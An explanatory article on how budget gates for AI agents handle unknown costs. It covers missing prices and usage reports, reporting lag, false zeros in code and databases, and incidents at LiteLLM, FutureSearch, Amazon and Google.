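# How budget controls for AI agents should handle unknown costs

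## What is a budget gate, and when is a cost unknown?

A budget gate is an automated check that adds an action's cost to past spending and allows the action only if the total is within a limit, called the cap. Companies put gates in front of AI agents because agents spend money without asking for approval at each step. They call language models that charge by the amount of text, run paid searches, rent cloud machines and sometimes buy things. If the cost, the past spending or the cap is missing, the result depends on the rule the gate's designer wrote for that case or, if there is no such rule, on how the code happens to handle a missing value.

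### How an agent spends money

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and gives it tools. The model reads the task and picks an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which picks the next action. The number of rounds isn't fixed in advance, so the same agent may finish in five rounds if it opens the right file first or need fifty if it doesn't.

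Providers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they set one price for what the model reads and another for what it writes:

cost of a call = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists the model Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A call that sends 10,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back therefore costs $0.04 plus $0.02, or six cents. Anthropic also charges $10 per thousand web searches and $0.08 an hour for sessions on its hosted agent service. Caching lowers the cost, because the provider keeps text it has already processed and, on this model, charges a twentieth of the normal input price to reread it.

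Much of an agent's work is rereading its own conversation history. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent with eight models on 500 software problems, four times each, and the agent sent the whole history back to the model at every round. If each round adds 2,000 tokens to that history, ten rounds send 110,000 input tokens in total and twenty rounds send 420,000, so doubling the rounds nearly quadruples the input. On Opus 5.5, before any cache discount, the input would cost $0.44 for ten rounds and $1.68 for twenty. Bai and colleagues found that input drove the cost even with caching switched on.

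They also found that the most expensive of the four runs on a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and at most thirty times as much. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a median geometric standard deviation of 1.34 between runs of the same task at the same setting. If costs follow the usual skewed (log-normal) distribution, the most expensive of four runs would cost a little under twice as much as the cheapest, so the two studies roughly agree. The spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, so estimates from past runs are off by the most dollars on expensive jobs.

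Asking models to predict their own token use helps only a little. In tests by Bai and colleagues, the predictions had a correlation of 0.39 at best with actual use and were systematically too low. Experts' difficulty ratings were also a weak guide. Of the tasks they rated at under fifteen minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. None of the eight models tested is current, and newer ones may forecast better.

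### The parts of a gate

If the cap is $5.00, the gate checks the six-cent call above by first looking up the model's price. It counts the 10,000 input tokens and, because the reply does not exist yet, uses the program's 1,000-token limit on the reply, which gives $0.06. It then reads the spending record, the stored list of charges so far, which totals $4.20. The new total would be $4.26, so the gate allows the call. If the earlier charges had totaled $4.97, the call could have brought the total to $5.03, and the gate would have refused it.

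This is a check before the call, and it has to work with an estimate. A check after the call waits for the provider's usage report, adds the real charge to the record and stops the agent if the total has passed the cap. This figure is more accurate, but the money has already been spent. Docker's *Budget* settings for agents work this way. The check runs between turns, and Docker warns that a run can exceed the cap by the cost of the turn in progress. The sample message in its documentation shows a run that stopped at $0.0312 against a cap of $0.0300. That overshoot is only about a tenth of a cent, but it can be much larger if the turn includes a long, expensive call.

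*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) compared the two approaches on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a two-cent cap. A gate that could refuse a call before it was made stayed within the cap in all 30 runs, while five alternatives exceeded it in all 30. The comparison somewhat overstates the gate's advantage, because three of the five alternatives limit the number of rounds rather than dollars, and Khan used a setting that makes a model's output nearly repeatable, so the 30 runs provide less evidence than 30 independent trials would. But the case for checking first barely depends on these results, since a gate that checks only after a call can't stop that call from exceeding the cap. Checking first does depend on the cost estimate, and when Khan simulated the same method with a cruder estimate, it overspent.

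Agents that work in parallel can exceed a budget together even when each request fits on its own. Say the record stands at $4.80 under the $5.00 cap, and two agents each ask to do a job that may cost $0.15. Checked separately against the record, both jobs fit, but together they bring the total to $5.10. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for the software layer that agents run on, therefore separates a preflight check, which holds nothing back, from a reservation, which sets aside part of the budget before an action starts to cover what it may cost. Once the first agent's $0.15 is reserved, only $0.05 is left, so the gate refuses the second job. If the first job then costs only $0.04, settlement replaces the reservation with that charge and returns the other $0.11. The second job now fits. The rule that computes how much to reserve is called the estimator.

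Alerts and dashboards show people what has been spent and leave the decision to them. The alerts-only budgets in Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* send an email when costs cross a threshold, but the agent keeps running while the email is unread. The newer kind in Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* is a gate because it pauses new use of the chosen service once estimated costs exceed the budget. An alert can also act as a gate if it triggers a block. On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, a customer can have a budget threshold trigger a rule that blocks new resources, though the block can take effect only as quickly as the cost data updates.

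### Five kinds of unknown cost

A cost is unknown if the gate has no trustworthy figure for it at the time of the decision. The definition includes timing because many of these costs become known a day later.

The simplest case is unpriced use, where the gate can count the tokens but has no price for them. This happens, for example, when an agent switches to a model released that morning and the gate's price table doesn't include it yet. Using the previous version's price can give the wrong cost. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens, while version 5.1 cost $10, so the old price would have overstated the input cost by a quarter. With another model, the old price might understate the cost.

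Sometimes the price is known but the usage report is missing. This can happen when a user presses "stop" while an agent is halfway through a long answer, because providers that send an answer piece by piece commonly put the token count in the last piece, which never arrives. In *Cancelling Stream Does Not Show Usage*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Joao_Abrantes posted code in which the usage field came back as "None" after a cancellation. A reply explained that OpenAI still records the billing on its side. Charges for a cancelled answer vary by provider. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers, lists on its *Streaming* page some where cancelling stops the billing at once and others that charge for the complete response. The missing cost can sometimes be calculated from a log of the requests. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of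 coding agents, used this method for runs that stopped before reporting their usage. For runs that had both a logged and a reported cost, the two matched to within ten cents.

A cost can be unknown to the gate because it has been incurred but not yet reported. The reporting lag is the time between incurring a cost and its appearance in the spending record. For example, an agent may rent cloud machines at nine in the morning, but the billing data that the gate reads at noon ends the night before, so it omits the rental. AWS updates its budget data up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. Google's spend caps for its Gemini models run about ten minutes behind, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*, and customers pay for any spending over the cap during that delay. A late report makes the gate's total for past spending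 too low, so the gate may decide wrongly even if it prices the next call to the cent.

Other costs have no firm maximum in advance. For example, an agent asked for a market study may decide how many helper agents to start, and Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to coordinate hundreds of them, or even more than a thousand. A single call can have the same problem. Khan points out that some models use hidden reasoning tokens that are billed but not covered by the limit on the reply. In these cases the cost is unknown because the work has not happened yet, not because of a fault, so the provider does not have the number either.

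The last kind is an uncertain outcome after a crash or a timeout. Suppose an agent orders a train ticket and the connection drops before the confirmation comes. The cost is the full fare if the sale went through and nothing if it didn't, and trying again may buy a second ticket. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* guide, written for businesses that take payments through the company, warns that a restored connection does not show whether the original request succeeded. Zhang's *Agent libOS* likewise never treats a missing response, a timeout or a dead process as evidence that nothing happened.

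Several of these problems can affect one action at once. For example, a cancelled call to an unpriced model lacks both a quantity and a price. The reason a cost is unknown can also change over time. The market study's cost has no firm maximum at the start, but once the helpers have finished, it may only be late.

### Known zeros, missing caps, and failing open or closed

A known zero is a cost that someone has established to be zero. For example, Anthropic does not bill a search that fails with an error. It also adds no fee when an agent fetches a web page, although the page's text still counts as input tokens. When Anthropic bills code execution separately, each organisation gets 1,550 free hours a month and pays five cents an hour after that, so a gate can treat code execution as free only while it has a reliable count of the hours used.

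A failed action can also have a known cost of zero, if there is evidence for it. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains that a retry is safe if the connection never opened, but that the result is ambiguous if the connection broke midway. In Zhang's design, the system releases an action's full reservation if it has certified proof that the action never started. Without that proof or a better measurement, it charges the maximum it had reserved. In each case, a price rule or a record of events supports the zero. An empty field is not evidence of zero cost, although much software adds it up as 0.

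A missing cap is different from an unknown cost, because the gate may have every cost to the cent but no limit to compare it with. Docker treats an unset limit as unlimited, and by default its runs have no budget. A blank cap is therefore the opposite of a cap of $0, which allows only costs known to be zero.

When a budget gate cannot complete its check, it fails open if it allows the action and fails closed if it refuses. Suppose the price lookup times out when an agent has spent $1 of its $5. Failing open lets the work continue but risks a charge that the gate never counted, while failing closed protects the budget but may halt a job that it could easily have covered. A gate that has the figures it needs and refuses because too little of the budget remains is working normally, so neither term applies. A product can use both behaviours. Docker's budgets fail open on unpriced models, which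 add nothing to the dollar total and produce a warning, but fail closed with an error before the run begins if an agent's settings refer to an undefined budget.

The same applies to limits in other units. Zhang's budgets cover calls to models and tools, bytes read from and written to files, processor time and peak memory, and Docker can cap tokens and working time as well as dollars. A cap in the resource's own unit needs no price, but it doesn't help when a usage count never arrives or a job has no firm maximum. It may also be a poor guide to spending. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens that tools returned to an agent raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

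How a gate should total usage depends on the unit. Processor time, like money, adds up across actions. A limit on peak memory applies to the highest level reached at any moment, so a gate that summed the peaks of successive actions would refuse far too early. Storage keeps costing money after the agent stops. When Google Cloud enforces a spend cap, for example, it pauses new requests to the capped service, but disks and machines that are already running keep adding to the bill.

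## How do costs go missing in AI agent systems?

When an agent calls a model, the provider counts the tokens and sends a usage report with the reply. The customer's software reads the report, looks up the model's price, multiplies it by the token count and adds the result to the spending record. The provider bills the customer from its own count. If a step on the customer's side fails, the charge is missing from the record but still appears on the bill, and the budget gate uses a total that is too low. Charges for tools and cloud machines are often not recorded through these steps at all.

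### A broken price file

LiteLLM is a gateway through which companies call many providers' models and track their spending. When it starts up, it downloads its price list from GitHub, or uses the backup copy that came with the installation if the download fails. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, on 27 January 2026, the maintainers accepted a contributor's edit with an extra curly bracket, which made the whole file unreadable. Installations that started up after that switched to their backup copies without logging a warning.

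The effect depended on the installation's age, since older ones had a backup price list with no entries for newer models, such as GPT-5.2 on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Calls to those models still went through, because LiteLLM looks up the price only after the reply arrives and catches any error in the lookup. According to the company, the only difference was "cost=0" on the request.

Users began to report the message "This model isn't mapped yet", and the maintainers reversed the edit after about twenty minutes. LiteLLM rates the severity as low and doesn't say how much spending went unrecorded. Costs may have gone missing for longer than the twenty minutes the bad file was online. The program fetches the list at startup, so an installation that started in that window could have kept its old prices until the next restart, which for a server may be days later.

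The company then made five changes. It now checks the file automatically when someone edits it, and the program logs a warning when it falls back to the backup. The company also added code to validate the list, tests for a bad download, and a test that the backup exists and covers common models. These changes make a bad file less likely and easier to notice. They don't change the zero recorded for a missing model, so a model that is missing from the list for some other reason would presumably still add nothing to the recorded cost. The program handles other missing data more strictly. If it can't get the keys it needs to verify a user's login, authentication fails.

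A complete price list can also produce a zero cost if the model is billed in a unit other than tokens. xAI's Grok Voice, a model for spoken conversation, has no token prices and bills by the second of audio. Pydantic, the company behind the agent-building library Pydantic AI, warns that token counts for such models "price to zero", and its library records the seconds as well. According to Pydantic's *Usage and observability*, OpenAI meters GPT-Live's spoken call in seconds but charges by the token for the model to which GPT-Live hands over work. A token cap therefore limits only part of the session. If the library has no price for a voice model, a dollar cap never stops the session, and the developer gets a warning after each response.

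Errors in the multiplication tend to lose part of a charge. OpenAI typically includes cached tokens in its input count, while Anthropic often reports them separately, according to LiteLLM's *Debugging a cost discrepancy*. Suppose an agent sends 100,000 input tokens to Opus 5.5, 90,000 of them from the cache. At the prices in the previous section, the 10,000 fresh tokens cost $0.04 and the cached ones $0.018, for a total of $0.058. Software that treats Anthropic's input count of 10,000 as the total records $0.04 and misses nearly a third of the cost. This error is harder to spot than a zero because $0.04 is an ordinary price for a call.

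### Usage reports that never arrive

Cancelling a streamed reply usually cuts off the last piece, which carries the usage report. A later post in the OpenAI forum thread on this problem announced a fix. Joao_Abrantes reran the same code with the latest version of OpenAI's software, but usage was still missing from the answer to the cancellation request, the rest of the stream, and the stored response fetched afterwards. Replies from the same model that ran to the end did include usage, which suggests the cancellation was the cause. This was one user testing one model, GPT-5 mini, and OpenAI may have fixed the fault since.

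Agent software can record a missing usage report as zero usage. sonh1230 reported a bug in a toolkit that returned zero for input, output and total tokens when a user aborted a run, even though the model had already written part of its answer. The toolkit added up usage only when it received the event that marks the end of a response. It also caught the abort error internally, so the developer's code finished normally with no sign that anything was missing.

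Usage data can also go missing when a connection drops, even if nobody pressed "stop". When a voice reply breaks off, Pydantic AI stores it as interrupted, with no usage, and Pydantic warns that the provider may still bill for what it generated. Sometimes part of the count survives because the provider sends usage figures during the stream as well as at the end. Strands Agents, another agent toolkit, used to crash if an Anthropic stream ended before its final event. According to the release notes for *python v1.35.0*, it now reads the usage accumulated from the events that did arrive, though that figure may still be lower than what the provider bills.

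Usage reports also go missing from replies that finish normally. Some services that copy OpenAI's interface include token usage in a streamed reply only if the request enables the `include_usage` option. In *Add stream_options.include_usage for OpenAI-compatible API token usage*, Elier (2026) traced a blank token counter in the code editor Zed to this option and changed the editor to enable it.

In other cases, the usage report arrives but the customer's own code discards it. In *Unable to get usage while using streaming function*, Maya could never get usage from replies streamed through LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. Another forum member explained that the usage came in a separate piece with no text, and Maya's code kept only the pieces with text. The framework's streaming mode can also matter. The user who posted *Token usage not included in output when stream_mode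 includes "messages"* got usage in the final response in one streaming mode but not in another, and reproduced the problem with an agent that had no tools.

Khan also cites four issues from Pydantic AI's public tracker, numbers 5445, 5379, 5304 and 5302, as cases where the usage field was missing or wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, Khan describes them as a wider mix of problems, including an ignored request to turn off a model's reasoning and poor visibility of compaction, the condensing of a long conversation to save space. An ignored setting can raise the cost without hiding it, since the provider may report the extra tokens correctly. As a group, the four issues are therefore weak evidence of missing usage. The evidence for compaction is firmer, because NewReleases' *pypi pydantic-ai 1.81.0* (2026) lists a fix to the usage totals for Anthropic's version of compaction among the library's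 changes in April 2026.

A gate that otherwise works can fail when usage reports are incomplete. In one of Khan's simulations, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the gate's cap when the provider reported half the true usage, and none did when the reports were accurate.

### Tools, machines and calls outside the gateway

Suppose an agent looks up forty companies in a paid database at five cents each. The database company charges $2.00, but its replies usually don't include a price. Pydantic AI's usage totals would show forty successful tool calls and no dollar amount. A failed lookup would not appear in the count, even if the database company charged for it. The library can cap the number of tool calls, but a free file search counts the same toward that cap as a paid lookup.

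When an agent rents a cloud machine, most of the cost may come after the agent's run ends. The command that rents the machine typically returns an identifier, and the charge depends on how long the machine stays on. If an agent finishes its work in ten minutes but leaves a $2-an-hour machine running for a 60-hour weekend, the charge is $120, of which about 33 cents comes from the run. The agent's software can't count the rest unless something keeps tracking the machine.

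Even one conversation with one provider can involve two separate charges. According to Pydantic, transcribing a user's speech may use a separate model with its own billing, so Pydantic AI keeps the transcription counts in a separate field and leaves them out of the token totals. A developer who caps total tokens may not realise that the cap excludes transcription.

Automatic retries can also hide costs. The software that connects a program to a provider often resends failed requests, and Pydantic notes that its library's request count leaves out these retries. If the first attempt timed out after the provider had done the work, the customer may pay for both attempts but receive a usage report for only one.

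Calls can also bypass the spending record. For example, a programmer may use the provider's key directly in a script instead of going through the company's gateway. The charge appears on the provider's bill, but the gateway has no record of it. LiteLLM tells customers to rule this out before looking for errors in its figures. A company can prevent most such calls by giving the provider's key only to the gateway.

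Comparing the record with the bill exposes many of these losses after the fact. LiteLLM suggests using at least seven days of data and comparing requests and each type of token separately, to show whether the count or the price is wrong. It treats a gap of more than about 10% as a sign of a miscount. Smaller gaps often come from rounding, or from a call just before midnight that the two systems assign to different days. This rule of thumb is loose for a large customer, since $4,900 of missing charges on a $50,000 monthly bill would fall below the threshold. For OpenAI, LiteLLM can make the comparison automatically and send an alert when its record captures too small a share of the bill. OpenAI's bill doesn't include the paid database, so the company needs a separate comparison for every supplier.

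### Late data and provider caps

The provider's bill is more complete than the customer's record, but a gate that relies on it has to wait. The overshoot this allows is roughly:

overshoot ≈ spending rate × (reporting lag + time needed to stop the work)

Google's Gemini caps have a ten-minute lag, and AWS's budget data can lag by twelve hours. If agents that spend $30 an hour stop as soon as the system detects that they have reached their limit, they can still overshoot by $5 with the Gemini lag and by $360 with the AWS lag. The overshoot grows as a company runs more agents, so a delay that was harmless in a trial with one agent may be a problem with two hundred.

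Usage data can also arrive late within a single conversation. After a Gemini voice model calls a tool, the usage data may arrive only with a later completed turn, according to Pydantic. A budget gate that checks spending in the meantime uses a total that is too low, even though nothing has failed.

AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic offer provider-side spending limits that apply to an account, an organisation or a workspace. Khan considers these stronger than any gate in the customer's software because the agent's code can't get around them. However, they can't give each agent in a session its own budget or add up spending across several providers. Khan therefore recommends using them as an outer limit and adding a gate for each agent within it.

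Spending can exceed a limit even if the limit can't be bypassed, because AWS and Google both act on delayed data. These limits do eventually cut off spending, but a company that can afford to lose at most $1,000 should set its limit below that.

Some overruns go undetected for far longer than any of these lags. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on several inside Amazon. According to Jacobs's retelling in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, one team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to match information about authors with product listings. The project failed and cost $1.8 million, 860% over budget, and the problem went undetected for five months. The percentage implies a budget of about $187,500. If the team spent the money evenly over those five months, the budget ran out in a little over two weeks.

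In a second case, Amazon took more than two weeks to catch a $134,000 overspend on a project to speed up deliveries. The overspend averaged at most about $9,600 a day. At that rate, a cap using data twelve hours old would have allowed an overshoot of up to $4,800. A third project, a financial audit tool, ran up about $541,000 in unexpected costs.

Jacobs does not say why the largest overrun went unnoticed. Amazon's systems may have lost the charges, or they may have recorded every dollar in a report that nobody opened. Better cost data would help only in the first case. Some signs suggest that the data were part of the problem. A senior employee told the *Financial Times* that it was hard to work out what anything involving AI cost, and engineers were building real-time spending tracking as well as automated limits. Amazon replied that these were small, isolated examples that did not represent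 how its teams use AI.

The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* argues that AWS sells the controls that would have caught the overrun, and lists batch pricing, caching, prompt routing and cheaper models. These lower the price of the work, so they might have made the overrun smaller, but they don't alert anyone when a project passes its budget.

### What Khan's catalog shows about how often this happens

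Khan compiled 63 confirmed incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and April 2026. Khan also lists 47 supporting entries: 28 gaps that a project's maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

Khan selected agent projects on GitHub with at least 1,000 stars that either offered a budget, cost or token limit or had a public issue with runaway cost in its title. Khan then searched the projects' issues for terms such as "budget", "runaway", "infinite loop" and "streaming usage". An issue entered the catalog if it gave a dollar loss or a multiplication of tokens, described a specific way the failure happened, or included a maintainer's acknowledgment of the wider problem. Of 167 candidates, 110 qualified.

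A second person, who could not see the original labels, then classified the entries again. Khan measures how well the two sets of labels match with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the two raters agreed no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agreed. They agreed on the type of case in 101 of 113 ratings, for a high kappa of 0.837. (The ratings outnumber the entries because Khan renumbered some entries during cleanup.) The types were fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement and feature request. Khan separately grouped the entries into 63 incidents and 47 others, so the kappa does not directly measure how reliable the count of 63 is.

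The raters agreed much less on what had caused each overrun. Their kappa across eight groups of mechanisms was only 0.44, partly because many cases fit more than one group. For example, a framework that ignores a limit on retries has both a retry loop and a dropped setting. Agreement was higher, with a kappa of 0.78, for cost observability, which is whether the people and software running an agent can tell what it is spending. Missing usage reports are a natural example. Khan puts 22 entries from nine frameworks in this group. Only the retry loop group is larger, with 27 entries from twelve frameworks. The 22 come from the full list of 110, so some may be feature requests or acknowledged gaps.

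These numbers show that the problem recurs in software that different teams wrote independently, but not how common it is. Khan picked projects partly because they had cost problems, so we can't conclude that a fifth of all overruns come from costs nobody could see. To check whether the search terms had created the pattern, Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without using those terms, and found qualifying issues in 12. Only one person classified those issues, and based more than half of the judgments on an issue's title and first comment.

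The catalog may well undercount missing costs in particular, because users file issues when they notice something wrong, such as a blank counter or an unexpectedly high bill. If a tool's charges never reach the spending record and the bill goes to an accounts department that doesn't know what to expect, the missing charges may go unreported.

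## What goes wrong when an unknown cost is recorded as zero?

When a cost is missing, programmers often have the program that adds up charges use zero, so that it can still compute a total and the agent keeps running. This false zero looks the same as a known zero in the spending record, so a budget gate treats a paid call as free. Usually the agent can then spend past its cap. But if another program uses the record to decide how much a team or service needs, a false zero can also stop work that should have continued.

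### How ordinary code produces a false zero

Most programmers would find nothing odd in the following pseudocode for a simple gate, but it can lose costs in several places.

```
# after each call
tokens = report.get("tokens", 0)      # no token count: use 0
try:
    cost = tokens * price(model)
except PriceNotFound:
    cost = 0                          # no price: use 0
save(run, cost)

# before the next call
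spent = database("SELECT SUM(cost) FROM charges WHERE run = 17")
if spent + estimate > cap:
    refuse()
else:
    allow()
```

The first instruction looks for a token count in the usage report and uses 0 if there isn't one. Programmers write defaults like this so that a missing optional field doesn't crash the program. The default is right for some fields, such as the number of web searches, which a provider may leave out when the model made none. But a model that read a request and answered it must have used some tokens, so here the 0 is always wrong.

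According to its release notes, LiteLLM *v1.101.0rc1* adds a cost to the final usage data in a streamed reply, but leaves it out both when the response is free and when the software can't work out the price. Code that replaces a missing cost with 0 therefore wrongly records responses with unknown prices as free.

The `try` and `except` lines record a cost of 0 when the price table has no entry for the model, as LiteLLM did during the price-file incident of January 2026. A lookup can also fail when the price file is intact. According to LiteLLM's *Model missing after Reload Price Data*, a new model's price may take a day or more to reach the file that customers' installations download, even after LiteLLM's support for the model has been announced. Until then, the software logs an error and records $0 for every call to that model.

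The lookup can fail even for a model that is in the file. Some companies that host other developers' models accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a customer may set up the connection as if the host were OpenAI. LiteLLM then looks for the model among OpenAI's prices, doesn't find it, and records the request's cost as $0, according to its *Custom LLM Pricing*. To prevent this, the customer has to name the company whose prices apply.

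Recording an unknown cost as null (a missing value) instead of 0 doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the database may leave it out of the total. According to the PostgreSQL database's documentation, SUM adds only the values that aren't null. If a run has charges of $1.20, null and $0.80, the sum is $2.00, with nothing to show that a charge is missing. If the query finds no charges, the result is null, "not zero as one might expect".

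A null total at least differs from a real $0, but programmers often remove the difference by using PostgreSQL's COALESCE function, which replaces null with another value, to turn an empty sum into 0. That makes sense for a run that has just started and has no charges yet, but it also produces 0 when charges exist and the query fails to find them.

Leaving the cost as null may not stop the agent either. In SQL, the database query language, comparing null with a number gives neither true nor false, and an "if" treats that result as not true. A SQL gate using the pseudocode's comparison would therefore allow the call. In Python, the same comparison raises an error if the cost is None, Python's empty value, and the outcome then depends on how the surrounding code handles the error.

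A value called "not a number", or NaN, does more damage than a zero. Computers use NaN for results with no meaningful numerical value, such as zero divided by zero. In JavaScript, multiplying a token count by a price that doesn't exist also gives NaN. Under IEEE 754, the standard that most computers follow for decimal arithmetic, adding anything to NaN gives NaN, and checking whether NaN is greater than another number always gives false. Once a NaN enters the total, "spending is greater than the cap" is false for the rest of the run, so the cap stops working even for charges with correct prices, whereas a false zero only leaves one charge out of the total.

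Whether NaN passes depends on how the test is written. The pseudocode refuses if the total is above the cap and allows everything else, so NaN passes. If it allowed only totals at or below the cap, NaN would stop the agent. Both versions give the same results for ordinary numbers, so tests without NaN won't reveal the difference. Some databases sort NaN above every ordinary number, so moving the comparison into the database could turn a gate that fails open into one that fails closed.

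JavaScript programmers often write `total || 0` to replace an empty total with 0, but the expression also replaces NaN with 0. If a fault has turned the total into NaN, this attempted repair makes things worse by erasing the charges recorded before the fault.

### How far past the cap an agent can spend

Suppose the cap is B and the record captures a constant share p of true spending, with the rest recorded as zero. The gate stops the agent when the recorded part reaches the cap:

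p × true spending = B

true spending = B / p

For a cap of $10, this gives:

| Share of spending with a price | True spending when the gate stops the agent | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10.00 | none |
| 90% | $11.11 | $1.11 |
| 50% | $20.00 | $10.00 |
| 10% | $100.00 | $90.00 |
| 0% | the gate never stops it | no limit |

Failing to record a tenth of the charges causes little overspending, but the overshoot grows quickly as the priced share shrinks. The formula also applies when charges are recorded at too low an amount. In the caching error from the previous section, the software recorded 69% of the true cost. If every call had the same error, a $10 cap would stop the agent after it had spent about $14.50.

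LiteLLM's price settings can cause a similar loss. When a customer sets any price for a model, the software stops using its standard price entry for that model, apart from the cache prices. LiteLLM's *Custom Model Cost Map* gives the example of a model whose price is higher for requests above 272,000 tokens. At the illustrative higher price of $4.40 per million tokens, an input of 300,000 tokens should cost $1.32. If the customer entered only the basic price of $2.20, the record shows half that, $0.66. The error affects only requests above 272,000 tokens, so a customer who checks a few smaller calls will find nothing wrong.

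B/p assumes that the missing charges are spread evenly through the run. If an agent spends $3 on an unpriced model and then switches to a priced one, the gate stops it at $13 of actual spending. If it spends $6 on the priced model and then switches to the unpriced one, the record stays at $6 and the gate never stops it. Both runs use the same two models, so a single estimate of p from last month's bill could be a poor guide to what one run can spend.

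The formula also assumes that the gate ends the whole run when the budget is spent, but many gates only refuse calls that don't fit within the remaining budget. Suppose the recorded total is $9.98 and the agent requests a call that the gate prices at $0.06. The gate refuses, because the total would be $10.04. The agent then tries an unpriced model, which the gate prices at zero. The total stays at $9.98, so the gate allows that call and every later call to the same model, whatever those calls actually cost.

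A company that knew what share of the agent's spending was priced could lower the cap to compensate. If half were priced, a $5 cap would stop the agent at $10 of actual spending. But a company that knew the share that well could probably record the missing charges too. And once someone adds the missing price, the lowered cap would stop the agent at $5 of actual spending, half the intended budget.

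### How FutureSearch stopped charging its customers

FutureSearch sells access to AI agents that do research and make forecasts. It deducts the cost of each job, plus a markup, from the customer's balance. In June 2026 the deductions stopped for six and a half days while the agents kept working and the model providers kept charging. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* (2026) explains what happened.

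The company sends its model calls through LiteLLM and tags each one with the customer and the task. LiteLLM stores these tags with the call's cost. Thirty seconds after a task ends, a billing program queries the database for the total cost of all calls from the last three hours that carry the task's tag. It then applies the markup and deducts the result from the customer's balance. If the query finds nothing, the program logs "no cost data found" and finishes normally.

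On 4 June, at 09:30 UTC, FutureSearch installed a newer version of LiteLLM to fix an unrelated problem with tool calls. Its tests showed that the fix worked. But the new version also removed tags sent by callers unless an administrator had allowed them. This was a security feature, meant to stop people from using false tags to charge their spending to another team or reach models they weren't supposed to use. FutureSearch hadn't allowed its own tags, so LiteLLM removed them. Calls still succeeded and LiteLLM still recorded the cost of each one, but the billing program couldn't match those costs to customers and tasks.

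FutureSearch's ledger recorded 265 deductions worth $1,189.44 on 3 June, 103 worth $47.96 on 4 June, two worth $1.00 on 5 June, and none on the next three days. In the 24 hours before the company found the fault, LiteLLM handled 74,636 requests that cost $1,507.95, and all of them were missing their tags. FutureSearch doesn't give a total loss, but if that day was typical, the providers charged it about $9,600 before billing resumed at 18:23 UTC on 10 June. The company decided not to bill customers retroactively for the work.

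The balances also served as budgets. FutureSearch's billing system kept checking them, but they no longer fell as customers used the service. In the formula, p was zero. A customer with a few dollars left could presumably have run jobs all week without reaching the limit.

None of the company's alerts fired because they were all set to trigger on high spending, and the recorded spending was zero. LiteLLM had logged a warning every time it removed a tag, and its release notes listed the feature as a breaking change, but nobody at FutureSearch noticed either. The company discovered the problem by accident, when an engineer who wanted to know what an experiment had cost opened the usual dashboard and found it empty. The dashboard was correctly showing that no tagged costs existed, but the engineer assumed it was broken.

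FutureSearch added two checks the same day, while the fault was still active, so it could see them respond to a real failure. An alert now fires if tagged spending falls below $5 in an hour, and the billing program reports an error whenever a finished task has no cost data. The company then moved to a newer version of LiteLLM without the security feature. LiteLLM's developers had removed the feature on 12 May, three weeks before FutureSearch installed the version that still had it. FutureSearch also now repeats critical cost alerts every hour instead of every eight hours.

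The new checks should catch another complete loss of tags, but they could miss a partial one. Spending of $1,507.95 a day averages about $63 an hour. If a fault removed 90% of the tags, about $6.30 an hour would remain, which is above the $5 threshold. The check on each task would still catch tasks whose calls had all lost their tags. But if every task kept a few tagged calls, each query would return a cost above zero. Neither check would trigger, and customers would pay about a tenth of the proper price.

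### How a false zero shut down Google's sign-in

On 14 December 2020, people around the world couldn't sign in to Gmail, YouTube and most other Google services for 47 minutes. A value wrongly recorded as zero had made a limit too tight, though the limit was on storage rather than money.

Google's User ID Service stores the identifier of every Google account and checks the credentials of signed-in users. An automated system adjusts the storage quota of the service's database according to how much the service uses. In October 2020, Google began moving the service to a new quota system but left parts of the old one running. Those parts wrongly reported the service's usage as 0, according to the Google incident report quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020).

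Nothing happened at first, because Google gives services a grace period before it enforces a change in quota. When the grace period ended, the automated system cut the quota to match the reported usage, and the database could no longer write new data. The database keeps several copies of its contents and has to coordinate updates among them, so within minutes most of the data it returned was out of date. For security reasons, the User ID Service rejects requests when it detects outdated data, so sign-in failed.

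Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but they "did not cover the scenario of zero reported load for a single service", according to the report quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage*. Usage can't plausibly be zero for a service that handles sign-in for every Google account, and a comparison with the previous reading would have shown the drop. The wrong reading appears to have lasted at least six weeks, and Google didn't find it in the time the grace period allowed.

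A timeline in GitLab's *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020) puts the quota cut at 11:43 UTC. Google's engineers had found the cause and a possible fix by 12:08. They turned off quota enforcement in one data centre at 12:22 and everywhere else five minutes later. Error rates were back to normal by 12:33. The engineers restored the service by removing the limit and did not have to correct the zero first.

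The outage also affected other companies. Google said it disrupted about 15% of requests to its cloud storage (Bergen and Grant, 2020, *Google blames Gmail, YouTube outage on error in user ID system*). GitLab, which hosts software projects, had degraded service for 52 minutes and couldn't use Google's support system to ask for help, because that required signing in. The one missing measurement that caused the outage also led to many more. SiliconANGLE reported that nearly all programs running on Google's cloud were unable to send in their usage and performance figures during the outage.

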